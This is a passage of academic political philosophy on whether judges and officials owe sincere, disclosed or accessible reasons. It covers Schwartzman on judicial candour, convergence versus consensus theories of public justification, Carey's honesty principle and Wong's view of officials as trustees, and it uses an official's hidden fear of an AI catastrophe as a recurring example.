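Schwartzman grants that the value of scrutiny gives some support to full disclosure, but he treats it as optional because a judge who gives one sincere and sufficient reason has already done her duty to the parties. This is plausible for the judge who prefers the broad reason, because the court as a whole decided on the narrow reason and later courts will read that one. If critics refute the narrow reason, they weaken the precedent, whatever reason its author privately preferred.

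The official's hidden reason has more influence than the judge's, because it affects what she drafts and whether she will agree to amend it. The argument from scrutiny therefore gives her a stronger reason to disclose. It does not prove that she has a duty to do so, since scrutiny of the security reason still has some effect. If that reason fails in public, opponents can demand repeal, and she must find another justification or give way. Sincerity also limits how long she can keep quiet. Once a critic convinces her that the security benefit is only 8, she is in the same position as in Case 3 and can no longer offer that benefit as a sufficient reason.

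### The prudential objections

Some critics think judges should sometimes trade sincerity for other goods. Idleman argues that courts keep their public standing partly through unanimity, and that too much candour can damage it. He also worries that too much candour could harm relations between colleagues and the clarity of the law.

Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge known for his pragmatism, goes further. Schwartzman's lecture quotes his comments on *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. Posner suggests three conservative justices may have joined reasoning they did not believe. If they had refused, a majority would still have voted to stop the recount, but no majority would have agreed on why. If only consequences matter, Posner writes, such dishonesty is regrettable but becomes "just another factor in the decision calculus".

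The amended principle does have a drawback of this kind. If colleagues ask a judge to sign an opinion that contains one reason he thinks sufficient and another he thinks wrong, he must ask them to remove the second. If they refuse, he must write separately. The court then publishes a split opinion, which may carry less weight as precedent.

Schwartzman mainly replies that judges should not make this trade at all. They owe the people they coerce a reason they believe, and the convenience of a united court does not cancel that duty. He also disputes the predicted harms. In some countries each judge gives a separate opinion, and the law there remains stable. The Supreme Court's unanimous ruling against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* still met massive resistance in the South. The deeply divided decision in *Bush v. Gore* caused no lasting loss of public confidence, according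 to a 2007 study he cites.

This evidence is inconclusive. Resistance to *Brown* shows that unanimity did not secure obedience, but a divided court might have met even more resistance, and Schwartzman admits that nobody can easily tell. *Bush v. Gore* is a single case. Schwartzman is right that his opponents' predictions are also speculative, but Posner's general position does not depend on any of them. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter will want to weigh them in each case, and the official could weigh the 50 she expects from preventing a catastrophe against whatever harm her dishonesty might do. To rule out that calculation, Schwartzman needs his claim that she owes people a reason she believes.

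His practical advice suits judges better than officials. He says that sincere justification is always possible on a court, because a judge who cannot accept her colleagues' reasoning can write her own opinion. A civil servant cannot add her own opinion to a ministry's public statement. If the ministry insists on a reason she doesn't believe, she can object internally or refuse to speak for the rule, and she may eventually have to resign.

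### Extraordinary cases

Schwartzman allows a narrow exception. When the law is morally illegitimate, a judge may have to choose between applying it, openly rejecting it, resigning, and subverting it by lying about what it requires. He cites Robert Cover's *Justice Accused*, a book about antislavery and the judicial process. For example, a judge might pretend to find a flaw in a slaveholder's papers so that someone who had escaped could go free.

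Schwartzman does not say exactly when such a lie is permissible, because that would require a fuller theory of political legitimacy and civil disobedience. But the judge must at least conclude either that she owes no justification to the parties or anyone else subject to the decision, or that the legal and political system is so deeply immoral that nobody could give them one. He expects this to be rare in most constitutional democracies.

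The antislavery judge lies because nobody can honestly justify the law to the person it enslaves. The official, by contrast, thinks her rule has an excellent justification and fears that people will reject it, which gives her no grounds for thinking she owes them no justification. Schwartzman adds, more loosely, that other moral considerations may outweigh sincerity in extraordinary circumstances. The official could appeal to that remark, since she may feel that a threat to all of humanity is as extraordinary as a case can be. But if the size of the danger were enough, anyone who believed in a large enough danger would be permitted to lie about it, and the people they deceived couldn't check whether it was real.

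In *Lying as a Political Wrong* (2019), Schwartzman considers a different kind of exception. Responding to the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, he suggests that where many people have stopped keeping to fair terms of cooperation, lying might be a moral wrong without being a political one. An official dealing with companies that routinely falsified their safety reports might try to use this argument, but she would also be lying to the many people in her audience who had kept to fair terms.

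## The convergence view and sincerity about other people's reasons

Schwartzman assumes that speakers offer reasons everybody can share, so sincerity only requires speakers to believe the reasons they give. On the convergence view, the supporters of a law may have no reason in common. A speaker may then have to say that a law is justified to someone by a reason the speaker thinks false, and Quong argues that people generally cannot say this sincerely. Gerald Gaus, whose book *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) gives the convergence view its most developed form, thought that saying this was ordinary.

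Baldwin Wong's *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* quotes an example from Gaus. Gaus thinks virtue theory is a mistaken account of social morality, and that enough argument would show this. He also thinks his virtue theorist colleagues have considerable warrant for their beliefs. While discussing property rules with one of them, he points out that her theory ranks rule *x* above rule *y*, and he believes that she has good enough grounds to endorse *x*. He has told her nothing he disbelieves, and he could have had the same conversation after telling her that he rejects her theory.

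The example depends on the word "warrant". Gaus thinks his colleague is entitled to prefer *x*, not merely that she does prefer it. He also thinks her theory is wrong, so convergence theorists need to explain how both can be true.

### Justified by one's own beliefs

In Billingham's opening example, Charles accepts the authority of the Torah and concludes that it would be wrong for him to eat pork. Deborah does not accept that authority and sees nothing wrong in his eating it. She can still recognise that Charles, given what he believes, has a reason not to eat pork.

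Convergence theorists call this open justification. A belief is openly justified to a person if it follows from her own beliefs after modest correction for errors and missing information. In the version that Billingham takes from Kevin Vallier, Gaus's co-author, one finds out what is openly justified to her as follows:

1. Start with everything she believes, values and aims at, together with her experience.
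2. Add relevant information that she could easily have obtained.
3. Correct obvious mistakes in her reasoning and plain contradictions among her beliefs.
4. Ask what follows from the result.

This test will exclude some of a person's beliefs and admit some ideas she has never considered. A false belief can also pass. Billingham's example is Aristotle's belief that the sun goes round the earth, which Aristotle reached by reasoning well from the evidence he had. Quong says that justification requires sound premises. This seems to imply that Aristotle's belief was unjustified, which Billingham thinks is plainly wrong. He cites the philosopher Christopher Eberle, who distinguishes whether an argument is sound from whether a person is rational to accept it. Her rationality depends on how she formed the belief and what other grounds she had.

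This kind of justification may still not be good enough for coercion. Steven Wall, a critic of the convergence view, holds that everyone in the same circumstances has the same reasons, the ones a flawless and fully informed reasoner would accept. On this view, Charles may have no reason to avoid pork if the Torah is not the word of God. Billingham replies that a fully rational version of Betty might have little in common with the real Betty, so an explanation that would satisfy the rational version does not explain to the real Betty why the state is coercing her. Modest corrections to her thinking avoid this problem because she could make them herself with a respectable amount of thought. Billingham also objects that Quong, by counting only reasons that Alf also thinks sound, lets Alf's beliefs settle what is justified to Betty.

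The convergence view counts all of a person's reasons for or against a law, but it requires that the law be justified to everyone. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham explains that a person has sufficient reason for a law only if her corrected beliefs rank it above having no law on the matter. Gaus calls the laws that pass this test her eligible set, and a law is publicly justified only if it is in everyone's eligible set. In one of Billingham's examples, Erica thinks a law is just when she considers only political values, but her religion gives her decisive reason to reject it. Billingham concludes that the law is not justified to her, whereas Quong would set her religious objection aside.

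This gives each person something close to a veto. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* describes the resulting objection, which it associates mainly with the philosopher David Enoch. The objection is that if an arrangement is illegitimate whenever a single person lacks sufficient reason to accept it, a diverse society may be unable to justify even liberal institutions. Billingham answers that people gain so much from coordinating through law that most would prefer an imperfect law to none, though he admits convergence theorists have more work to do here.

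### What the revised condition allows and forbids

Because nobody can check a law against the beliefs of millions of people, Billingham weakens Quong's condition about B. Under his revised sincerity condition, A may support a law only if

1. A believes that he is justified in endorsing it, and
2. A does not believe that it cannot be justified to B.

He illustrates this with a safety net that would pay the long-term unemployed an income. One supporter follows the libertarian Robert Nozick, who held that private property is legitimate only if it leaves others no worse off than they would have been before anyone owned anything. She thinks that without the safety net the unemployed would be worse off than that. Another follows Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. A third, a Christian, cites the commands in Deuteronomy and Isaiah to help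 the poor.

Each of them believes the law is justified, so each meets the first half of the condition. Each can also see how the others reach the same conclusion from their own beliefs, so nobody has reason to think the law cannot be justified to the rest. On Billingham's view, the Christian can therefore sincerely tell the Nozickian that she is justified in endorsing the law, which is what Quong says Alf cannot tell Betty. The Christian would be insincere only if he pretended to accept Nozick's theory.

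The negative wording of the second half has a drawback, because it protects someone who avoids finding out. A legislator who suspects that a bill would be intolerable to some small sect, and so avoids meeting its members, does not yet believe that the law cannot be justified to them. Quong's version is harder to evade because it requires a reasonable belief that the other person is justified. Billingham also drops "reasonably" from the first half, so a supporter who has talked himself into a law could satisfy it. His condition would be more convincing for officials if it required them to make reasonable enquiries, since they have the staff and time to do so.

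The condition still forbids a good deal. According to Wong, Vallier complains that people misread the convergence view as permission to offer any reason that works. Vallier says that dishonesty is disrespectful whether or not reasons have to be shared. Billingham also uses open justification to explain why it is wrong to rely on Betty's information when Alf knows it is false. Suppose someone today supports a law because he believes, as Aristotle did, that the sun orbits the earth. That belief was openly justified to Aristotle, but it isn't to anyone today, because the evidence against it is now so easy to find that the belief would not survive modest correction.

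Billingham says the same about bad inferences. If Alf can see an obvious flaw in Betty's reasoning from her beliefs to the law, he cannot sincerely treat that reasoning as a justification.

Billingham argues that Alf should not simply take Betty's word for a reason he can't follow, even though open justification depends on her perspective. If he did, he would be helping to coerce her without being able to see how the coercion is justified to her. Her reason must be intelligible, meaning that others can recognise it as following from her own beliefs and standards even if they reject those. Billingham borrows a distinction from Lucas Swaine between reasons that are inaccessible to Alf, because they rest on experiences he has not had or premises he rejects, and reasons that are incomprehensible to him. Alf may appeal to the first kind but not the second. A reviewer raised the hard case of a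 belief that Betty bases on mystical perception of God's commands. Billingham thinks it can be intelligible if it belongs to a reasonably coherent outlook, but he says he cannot answer such cases fully.

Alf thinks Betty's religion and her astronomy are both false, but he may rely only on her religion, because easily available evidence would lead her, by her own standards, to give up the astronomy. This test works well for beliefs about planets and the existence of God. It is less clear for beliefs such as the date of a scripture, or the safety of a new drug on which studies conflict, because people disagree about what the easily available evidence proves.

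### Does open justification presuppose relativism?

Quong accepts that open justification is a kind of justification but denies that it is the kind a law needs. He thinks Alf would need a theory of knowledge that is moderately relativist about reasons, on which conflicting systems of belief can each be justifiable for the people who hold them. Many reasonable citizens reject this theory. Some religious people, for example, think that the truth is available to anyone with a clear mind and an open heart, and that those who miss it have made a mistake.

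Billingham points out that Quong elsewhere accepts that a person can be justified in believing something false if she reasons blamelessly from limited evidence. That weakens the claim that justification always needs true premises. Quong can still say that a blameless but false belief is not enough to justify a law.

Wong sides with Quong against the convergence view, but on other grounds, which concern the duties of officials as trustees. He rejects the charge of relativism because he thinks Quong confuses two levels. Individual citizens hold their own theories of knowledge, and some are relativists while others believe in a single truth. Political philosophers have to take the existence of these conflicting outlooks into account as a social fact, but no citizen has to adopt it as a creed. In Wong's example, Ada is a Catholic who supports a progressive welfare policy because the Gospel of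 Matthew tells her to treat others as she would want them to treat her, and Ben is an atheist who follows Rawls. Each may think the other's argument unjustified and their own truth available to everyone, yet still understand that the other's argument is justified relative to the other's doctrine.

Wong is right that people can follow an argument without being relativists. Deborah doesn't need a theory of knowledge to understand why Charles refuses pork. But Wong's answer leaves part of the difficulty, because Billingham's condition depends on what A believes about B after modest correction. A believer might think that an hour of honest reflection would bring Betty to his faith. He would then think that his religious reason for closing shops on Sunday is also a reason for the corrected Betty. He would sincerely meet both halves of the condition while supporting a law that rests on his creed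 alone.

A convergence theorist has to tell him that an hour's reflection would not have that effect, or that conversion is not a modest correction. Either reply is a claim about what other people are justified in believing, and he rejects it. Neither is relativism, since both leave open whether his religion is true. Quong is therefore right that the convergence view requires a commitment that some citizens lack, though the commitment is weaker than the one Quong describes.

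Convergence theorists can disagree with each other in the same way. Billingham imagines a law that makes car owners buy and maintain a device to clean their exhaust. Becky thinks the law is justified to everyone because, after modest correction of their views, people would accept the evidence that the device works and think it worth the cost. Colin accepts the same theory of public justification but thinks Becky has corrected people's views too much. He says the science is disputed and some people would reasonably conclude that the device costs more than it is worth.

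Wall sees a dilemma. If the state enacts the law, it imposes a contested view of legitimacy on people like Colin, which resembles the authoritarianism that convergence theorists object to. If it waits until everyone agrees that a law is publicly justified, it will enact almost nothing. Billingham accepts the first option. He thinks the correct account of public justification applies even when some citizens deny that a law meets it, since respect for people's beliefs and values need not extend to their beliefs about legitimacy. If Becky and Colin were legislators, Billingham's sincerity condition would let Becky vote for the law and forbid Colin to. Both can be sincere even though at most one of them is right about whether the law is justified.

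### Restraint on proposals

Consensus theorists ask people to hold back certain reasons. Vallier would instead let them argue from any reasons they like, but ask them to hold back certain proposals. In Billingham's summary, a person should not support a law if she knows that it cannot be publicly justified and her support is likely to get it enacted.

The two kinds of restraint can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose one legislator argues from Isaiah for a safety net that everybody has sufficient reason to accept. Another defends a ban on carrying knives by appealing only to public safety, although she knows that members of a religious minority must carry a ceremonial blade and have decisive reason to reject the ban. The first legislator violates a rule about reasons, at least until he adds a public reason, while the second legislator's argument complies with it. Only the second legislator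 violates Vallier's rule.

The words about enactment largely determine whom the rule binds, because a legislator or minister can often turn a proposal into law, while one voter's support hardly ever makes the difference. Gaus and Vallier also compare democratic politics to a market, in which people pursue their own concerns and the competition between them can produce a publicly justified result. They therefore leave ordinary citizens free to campaign and vote for whatever reasons they have, and place the duty on those who make the law, a group that includes officials who draft rules in a ministry. Billingham adds that someone who calls a bill publicly justified while knowing that it isn't is insincere, even if the bill has no chance of passing.

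Vallier sets a looser standard for opposing laws than for making them. He thinks Ada may vote against a law for purely religious reasons, because blocking a law does not coerce anyone. Wong's counterexample is a state that prohibits same-sex marriage. If Ada votes down a bill to permit it, she helps keep in force a restriction that Ben, who is gay, could reasonably reject. This shows that opposing a law is not always harmless, but it does less damage to the convergence view as a whole, because the existing prohibition also needs a justification, and Ben would rather have no such law. A convergence theorist can say that Ada's vote is wrong because it preserves an unjustified law, and would still be wrong if she had given a secular reason.

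### Unshared reasons, shared standards

The test of intelligibility may admit too many reasons. Vallier treats standards for assessing reasons as belonging to particular people. Divine revelation can be one such standard, and a Christian's version has the same standing as a Muslim's. Tyndal asks what this implies about a man who believes that unicorns live on the summit of Everest. If standards of evidence vary from person to person, others can criticise what he infers from the belief but not the belief itself. If standards of inference vary as well, they can criticise him only for breaking his own rules. Vallier says intelligibility might exclude reasons based on poor inferences and bad information, but Tyndal asks whose standards determine whether an inference is poor.

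The problem is serious because a single good objection can defeat a law. In Tyndal's example, a town wants to prohibit littering. One citizen objects that litter raises property values, benefits the environment and never endangers anybody. When his neighbours ask for evidence, he says he just has an intuition. Without any shared standard, they cannot give the natural reply that an intuition is not evidence, and if his objection stands, it would be wrong to impose the law on him.

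Tyndal's solution, soft convergence, admits unshared reasons as long as they meet shared standards of evidence and inference. He calls such reasons accessible, meaning that others can assess them by standards they share with the speaker. Vallier had treated an accessibility requirement as a mark of the consensus view, but Tyndal thinks it can be separated from the rule that only public reasons count. If a person's religious or moral outlook meets the same standards as everyone else's claims, he sees no point in also requiring it to be public.

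Tyndal's standard handles sincerity better than intelligibility does. When Alf says that Betty is justified, he can check her evidence by standards he accepts, and he no longer has to vouch for a belief whose only merit is that it fits her other beliefs. The improvement is clearest for factual claims. Everyone can ask what the studies show about litter, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence that contemplation is the highest good. If basic values need evidence, Tyndal's standard may exclude most moral outlooks, including secular ones. If they don't, Alf is still relying on a value he thinks mistaken, and Quong's objection still applies.

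Tyndal does not say which religious reasons would pass. Vallier thinks that a standard of accessibility would admit an argument against abortion based on God-given souls, and Tyndal replies that nobody can tell until someone spells out the standards. He mentions Samuel Freeman's suggestion to admit settled scientific theories that experts generally accept, such as genetics, relativity and natural selection, even where most citizens reject them. "Shared" would then mean something closer to "accepted by those who have studied the matter", and the man with the intuition about litter may feel excluded.

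### What a speaker's reasons tell other people

Apart from what speakers owe their listeners, sincerity may also matter because of what people learn about one another from the reasons they give. Weithman (2010), in *Religion, Citizenship and Obligation*, reads Rawls's rules for public reasoning as a solution to a problem of assurance. Even in an ideally just society, which Rawls calls well-ordered, fair terms of cooperation can break down. Everyone does better if all keep to the terms, but each may do better still by breaking them while the others comply, and people who expect others to break the terms will want to do so first. Thomas Hobbes's answer was a sovereign who punishes offenders severely enough to make cheating unprofitable. Rawls wanted citizens to keep the terms freely, out of a commitment to justice, which requires each to know that the others are committed too.

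On Weithman's reading, people supply this knowledge when they use public reason to argue about basic political questions. They show that they accept the shared conception of justice and are willing to be judged by it. Wong quotes another work in which Weithman says this succeeds "so long as they can be assumed sincere". If people often gave public reasons they did not believe, listeners would learn nothing about a speaker from hearing one. An insincere official therefore does some harm even if nobody catches her, because she makes everyone else's public reasons slightly weaker evidence.

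Critics think Weithman has assumed what people need to find out. Thrasher and Vallier, in *The Fragility of Consensus*, argue that public reason is a fragile means of assurance. Zhang (2018), in *Public reason secularism*, reports the complaint that it is "cheap talk", since someone who intends to defect can use the same words just as easily. Kogelmann and Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, propose that officials reassure one another through convergence discourse, which they liken to a blood oath. In Zhang's description, people learn doctrines they do not hold and offer each listener reasons drawn from that listener's own doctrine. The effort this takes is supposed to show that they are serious.

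Making an effort to learn other people's reasons separates honest officials from dishonest ones only if the honest ones have more to gain from being trusted. Suppose a committed official gains 8 from her colleagues' trust, because she wants to cooperate with them for years, while a pretender gains only 3 before they find him out. A speech about the general welfare takes no effort, so both will give it and the colleagues learn nothing. Learning enough of a colleague's theology to argue from it takes effort that counts as a loss of 5. The committed official still comes out ahead by 3, but the pretender would lose 2 and won't bother. Colleagues can then infer that someone who has made the effort is probably committed. If the pretender also stood to gain 8, he would do the reading too, and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart.

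Benjamin Hertzberg, in *Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018), objects that politicians answer to voters, so nobody knows how much they lose on balance by what they say. If many people in the pretender's district share the colleague's religion, his new knowledge of it might win him votes worth 4. His net loss is then only 1, so he will make the effort. His colleagues cannot easily tell how much of his loss the votes have offset. The objection applies to any costly signal from an elected politician, but it is especially awkward here because candidates win votes by talking to people in terms of their own beliefs.

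Zhang, who defends the consensus view, objects that the method would be hopelessly inefficient. A family of five choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Norway can find out what each member wants, but a country of strangers cannot study every doctrine its members hold, especially as new groups keep arriving. Kogelmann and Stich could reply that the method needs some inefficiency, because a signal that took no effort wouldn't be evidence of commitment. Zhang's objection succeeds if the method takes so much effort that even committed people won't use it, which is probably true for a whole citizenry but may not be for a few hundred legislators who deal with one another every week.

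*The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* compares public reason and convergence discourse in a formal model of a just society that too many non-compliers have entered. In that model, public reason fails completely to restore order, and convergence discourse does better but also has critical limits. Neither result transfers directly to existing governments. Weithman stresses that Rawls was describing what would keep an ideally just society stable for the right reasons. He finds it much less plausible that people in an imperfect society must avoid a way of arguing merely because it would weaken such stability in a just one.

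## Declaring what one believes, and the objection that officials are trustees

When someone argues from a doctrine she doesn't hold, her listeners may wonder whether she is being honest, so she can tell them what she believes. Rawls allowed such arguments, for a limited purpose, if the speaker made her own position clear. Brian Carey, in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* (2018), proposes a general rule that people may offer any reason in politics as long as they declare what they think of it. Baldwin Wong replies that this may be enough for a conversation, but that officials owe more because the power they use belongs to everyone.

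### Arguing from premises one rejects

Declaration is one of two kinds of political speech that Rawls says can support public reasoning but are not part of it. In declaration, people state their own comprehensive doctrine and show how it leads them to accept a reasonable political conception of justice, in order to reassure others. For example, when citizens quarrel over public money for church schools, each side may start to doubt that the other accepts basic constitutional values. Rawls thinks it wise for both to explain how their doctrines support those values.

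In conjecture, a speaker argues from what she takes to be someone else's doctrine and tries to show him that he can accept a reasonable political conception without giving up that doctrine. An atheist might suggest to a believer that tolerating other faiths is one of the limits God sets to human liberty. Rawls requires her to explain her intentions openly and to "state that we do not assert the premises from which we argue". Her purpose must be to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly her own. Without the disclaimer, the believer might think she shares his faith and trust her reading of it for that reason.

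Rawls intended conjecture to bring people to accept basic liberal ideas, which is a narrower purpose than winning votes for a bill. The proviso still applies to an official who uses conjecture.

In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, Schwartzman (2012) developed the idea of reasoning from conjecture to answer the objection that political liberalism cannot settle conflicts between public reasons and a person's non-public ones. If a man's religion tells him to reject political values, repeating those values is unlikely to persuade him, but a liberal may be able to reason with him from within his religion. Schwartzman defends the practice against charges that it is insincere, that it is culturally imperialist, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a faith.

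Because of the worry about authority, a speaker needs knowledge as well as candour. Schwartzman argues that the speaker must have considerable expertise in the doctrine she argues from (cited in Badano and Nuti 2019, *The limits of conjecture*), and suggests that she set out her scholarly credentials (as reported in Clayton and Stevens 2019, *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*). Some believers will still say that only a person raised in the faith can understand it. The reply is that a doctrine nobody else can learn is hardly a suitable basis for political power.

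Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, thinks politicians can use conjecture as long as they disclose their own beliefs and their purpose, and are open to changing their minds, even about liberalism. His example is Bernie Sanders, the American senator, who spoke at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution, while running for president in 2015. Sanders, a secular Jew, quoted Matthew and Amos to about 12,000 people and argued that Christians should find vast inequality intolerable. He told them he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible. Most of the students kept their conservative views, but some appreciated his sincerity and a few came to support him. Sanders was also campaigning on economic policy, so his speech went beyond the purpose Rawls had in mind for conjecture.

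Clayton and Stevens accept both conditions but point out that a speaker can meet them and still seem disingenuous. Her listeners may suspect bias, or find it arrogant for an outsider to explain their religion to them. Disclosing her own view can make matters worse. Suppose she says that she thinks their premise is false, and that there is good evidence against it, but that it would support liberal politics if true. This is honest, but she may sound as if she is humouring them. Clayton and Stevens would usually leave the task to reasonable members of the same faith.

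Badano and Nuti doubt that even these members will often succeed. A conjecture has to persuade people first about their religion and then about politics, and they may reasonably disagree at each step. A listener with a 70 per cent chance of accepting each of three independent steps would have only about a 34 per cent chance of accepting all three.

These are objections to conjecture as a method of persuasion, and a speaker may be honest without being persuasive. But they suggest that someone who hides her disbelief may win over more people than someone who admits it.

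### Carey's honesty principle

Carey's honesty principle, as *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* quotes it, covers any reason that someone gives for a political proposal, whether or not the reason is public. The speaker must "publicly declare" whether she considers it a public reason strong enough to justify the proposal. Carey does not require speakers to believe the reasons they offer. He applies the principle to both officials and ordinary citizens.

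Carey's principle does not limit which reasons people may use. A legislator may quote scripture, or repeat an economic argument she thinks feeble, as long as she says what she thinks of it. Unlike Schwartzman's principle for judges, it does not, as worded, require anyone to give at least one reason she believes sufficient, so a politician could recommend a law with five arguments and declare all five inadequate.

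The required declaration combines two questions, whether the reason is public and whether it is sufficient. A speaker who simply answers no might mean any of three things:

- She thinks the reason justifies the proposal but is not public, as a believer might think of a divine command.
- She thinks the reason is public but too weak to justify the proposal.
- She thinks it is neither public nor sufficient.

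A listener would want to know which she meant, so it is more useful to read the principle as requiring a separate answer to each question.

Carey responds to the objection that it is disrespectful to give someone an argument one thinks is bad. He appeals to what Rawls calls the burdens of judgement, the sources of disagreement among intelligent and well-meaning people, such as vague concepts, complex evidence and different life experiences. Because these affect the speaker too, she may be wrong to think the argument is flawed, and offering it gives other people a chance to correct her. Carey concludes that a speaker who does not lie about her beliefs or intentions is "not necessarily treating" her listener "as a less than reasonable person".

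This is convincing for a speaker who wants to know whether she has made a mistake. It is less convincing for one who is certain the argument is worthless and offers it because it persuades people. Another of Carey's examples applies more widely. A committed utilitarian who teaches philosophy presents the best case for rival theories, and several of her students give up utilitarianism as a result. She may think she could be mistaken, but Carey says she would be doing nothing wrong even if she were certain, because her students expect a teacher to present each popular view at its best.

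Carey considers manipulating someone by withholding information that would lead them to the "wrong" conclusion, or by presenting information misleadingly so that they reach the "right" one. If a speaker has to say what she thinks of her own argument, listeners know when to be careful. Carey claims only that this requirement would "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of attempts at manipulation, so a few successful attempts would not refute him.

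The principle does less to prevent withholding than misleading, because it covers only the reasons that someone offers. A speaker can comply with its wording by giving one reason and truthfully declaring that she thinks it public and sufficient, while withholding another that matters more to her. According to Wong, Carey also thinks that people should not hide their real reasons in order to deceive, but the declaration does not enforce this wider duty of honesty.

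Carey's rule also has a practical attraction. Tyndal cites him as arguing that if people are allowed to use non-public reasons, more of them may join public debate, and their agreements may be more stable.

### Power held in trust

Wong thinks that Carey and the convergence theorists make the same mistake. They describe how to respect someone in a conversation, where it is enough to be honest and to make one's thinking understandable. An official also exercises power, and Wong argues that she exercises it for others:

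1. Citizens jointly own the coercive power of the state. Wong takes this from Rawls, who describes political power as the power of free and equal citizens as a corporate body.
2. An official is one of the owners, but in her office she is also a trustee, who manages the power on behalf of them all.
3. A trustee must act in the owners' common interest, and she must answer to them for what she does.
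4. The owners may disagree about what their common interest requires. The trustee may not ignore their doubts and do whatever she thinks is right. She must explain her decision by standards that they share with her and can use to assess it.
5. She therefore owes them accessible reasons.

In Wong's example, Ada and Ben own a grocery store together and take turns buying the stock. Ada comes back with several large boxes of ice cream, and when Ben asks why, she says she loves chocolate ice cream. Her answer is honest and Ben understands it, but she has spent the store's money as if it were her own. Ben may still be happy with the purchase, because Ada happened to buy another flavour that he likes. Wong thinks this doesn't matter, since she never considered what the store needed. If she had said that local customers like ice cream and the store would make a profit on it, Ben could have disagreed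 with her forecast without feeling that she had ignored him.

The shared standard need not produce agreement. Wong compares an official to a fund manager whose client dislikes the shares she has picked. The client may expect the shares to fall, but he can see that she is trying to make money for him, and he can judge her explanation by that aim. On Wong's account, a trustee would owe accessible reasons even if they gave nobody the assurance that Weithman hopes for.

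A convergence theorist could reject the first step and say that each citizen privately owns an equal share of political power. An official would then be a trustee only for the people who voted for her, and could give reasons that only they accept. Wong answers with the political philosopher Anna Stilz's argument that people have a strong interest in seeing themselves as joint authors of the institutions that govern them. If everyone used a private share of power to pursue private aims, few people would regard the resulting compromise as their own. Wong thinks that citizens would feel less alienated if they saw power as common property. This may be true, but he offers no evidence, and a group that keeps losing votes may not feel like an author of the laws whether power is described as private or common property.

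The convergence theorist has a better reply, which accepts that power is held in common. Wong's example makes Wong's task easier because Ada never thought about Ben. If Ada instead knew that Ben wanted strawberry ice cream for his daughter's party, she might buy strawberry for his reason and chocolate for her own. They would share no reason for the purchase, yet she would have taken him seriously as an owner. On the convergence view, an official does something similar when she makes sure that each citizen has sufficient reason for a law.

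Wong could say that the money belongs to the store, which exists to make a profit. That settles the matter for a store, whose owners know its purpose, but he concedes that the shared goals of a state are usually vague. The comparison with a store doesn't resolve the disagreement between consensus and convergence theorists about whether a state should serve only the purposes its citizens share or may also serve their separate purposes.

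The trustee argument is strong against Carey, however. A councillor might say, "I support the new bypass because it will raise the value of my house, and I know that this is not a public reason." She would be fully obeying the honesty principle, and everyone could follow her reasoning, but she would also be abusing her office. As Wong points out, an official can be honest and intelligible while using public power for her own interests or her party's.

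He also answers Carey's argument about testing one's own mistakes. Officials can try out doubtful arguments in universities, clubs and churches, where nobody is deciding how to use the state's power. If they do this in the political forum, citizens may misunderstand the experiment and conclude that the officials have betrayed their trust.

### Whether manipulation can be honest

Suppose Ada tells Ben that she doesn't believe a certain reason, and that she is offering it because it seems justified from his point of view. Carey thinks her openness largely protects him. Wong thinks she is still encouraging him to believe something she considers false, and using him to get the outcome she wants. He concludes that this is disrespectful and manipulative even though she is honest about it.

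He thinks the utilitarian professor is a misleading example because a teacher should not aim for a particular result, and nobody's life depends on how the class discussion ends. If the professor entered government and encouraged her colleagues to hold false beliefs so that they would vote for the law she thought best, she would be manipulating them, even if they were pleased with the law.

Part of this disagreement is about what "manipulation" means. If manipulation requires withholding information or presenting it misleadingly, as in Carey's account, a completely open speaker cannot manipulate anyone. Wong uses the word more broadly, and ordinary usage supports him to some extent. A minister could admit that he doubts hackers could shut down a hospital and still frighten his audience into agreeing with him by showing an hour of film of dying patients.

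Ada's plain statement to Ben is a less clear case of manipulation. Ben knows that she rejects the premise and wants the law, which is what he most needs to know to be on his guard. If he already believed the premise, she has only pointed out what follows from it. Wong shows that a declaration does not rule out manipulation, but not that everyone who argues openly from another person's beliefs is a manipulator.

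Wong has two further objections that do not depend on the definition. First, politics is competitive, so even if Ada sincerely wants to help Ben think clearly, he will suspect her motives, and distrust may spread. Second, officials tend to know more than most citizens and to be better at persuasion. If they are allowed to use any reason they like, they have more ways to influence people who cannot judge whether a proposal is good for them. Wong thinks limiting officials to accessible reasons protects the public better than requiring them to be honest.

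The worry about unequal skill is serious for Carey, because a declaration helps only the people who hear it, and a newspaper may print the argument and cut the disclaimer. But skilled officials can also take advantage of Wong's alternative. Even if they are limited to accessible arguments, they can choose the ones that the public is least able to examine. A forecast of hospital costs, for example, appeals to standards that everyone shares, yet few people can check the model behind it.

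### What a trustee must disclose

Wong's argument concerns the grounds on which officials may use power, and he says little about how many of those grounds they must reveal. An official who gives citizens one accessible reason appears to meet Wong's requirement, at least in what she says. The fund manager owes her client an explanation he can assess, but Wong does not say she must tell him everything she thinks.

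But he also holds that officials must *decide* on accessible grounds, so an official can do wrong even when her public explanation is faultless. Suppose Ada buys the ice cream because she loves it, then truthfully tells Ben that it will sell well, which is a good and accessible reason. On Wong's account she has still failed in her duty, because she made the decision without thinking of the store. Telling Ben her real reason would reveal that she had misused the money, but it would not correct the misuse.

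Unlike Ada, the official who fears an AI catastrophe is trying to protect the people whose power she holds. If they can assess her fear by shared standards, she may base the testing rule on it, and the accessibility requirement gives her no reason to hide it. If they cannot, then on Wong's argument she may not base the rule on that fear, and disclosing it would only reveal that she had done so. The requirement itself does not oblige her to name her main reason in either case.

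Her duty to answer for her decisions may oblige her to disclose her actual reasons. Suppose the fund manager buys shares in a shipping company chiefly because she expects a war to push up freight rates, but tells her client only that the company has good earnings. If he asks whether the earnings are why she bought the shares and she says yes, she has lied to him. Even if he never asks, he can assess the earnings but not the risk, because he does not know how much of his money depends on her forecast of a war. He has a strong claim to know the reason that will guide what she does next with his money, though not every thought she has about the market. Wong does not draw this conclusion, but an official's duty to answer to citizens as owners supports it.

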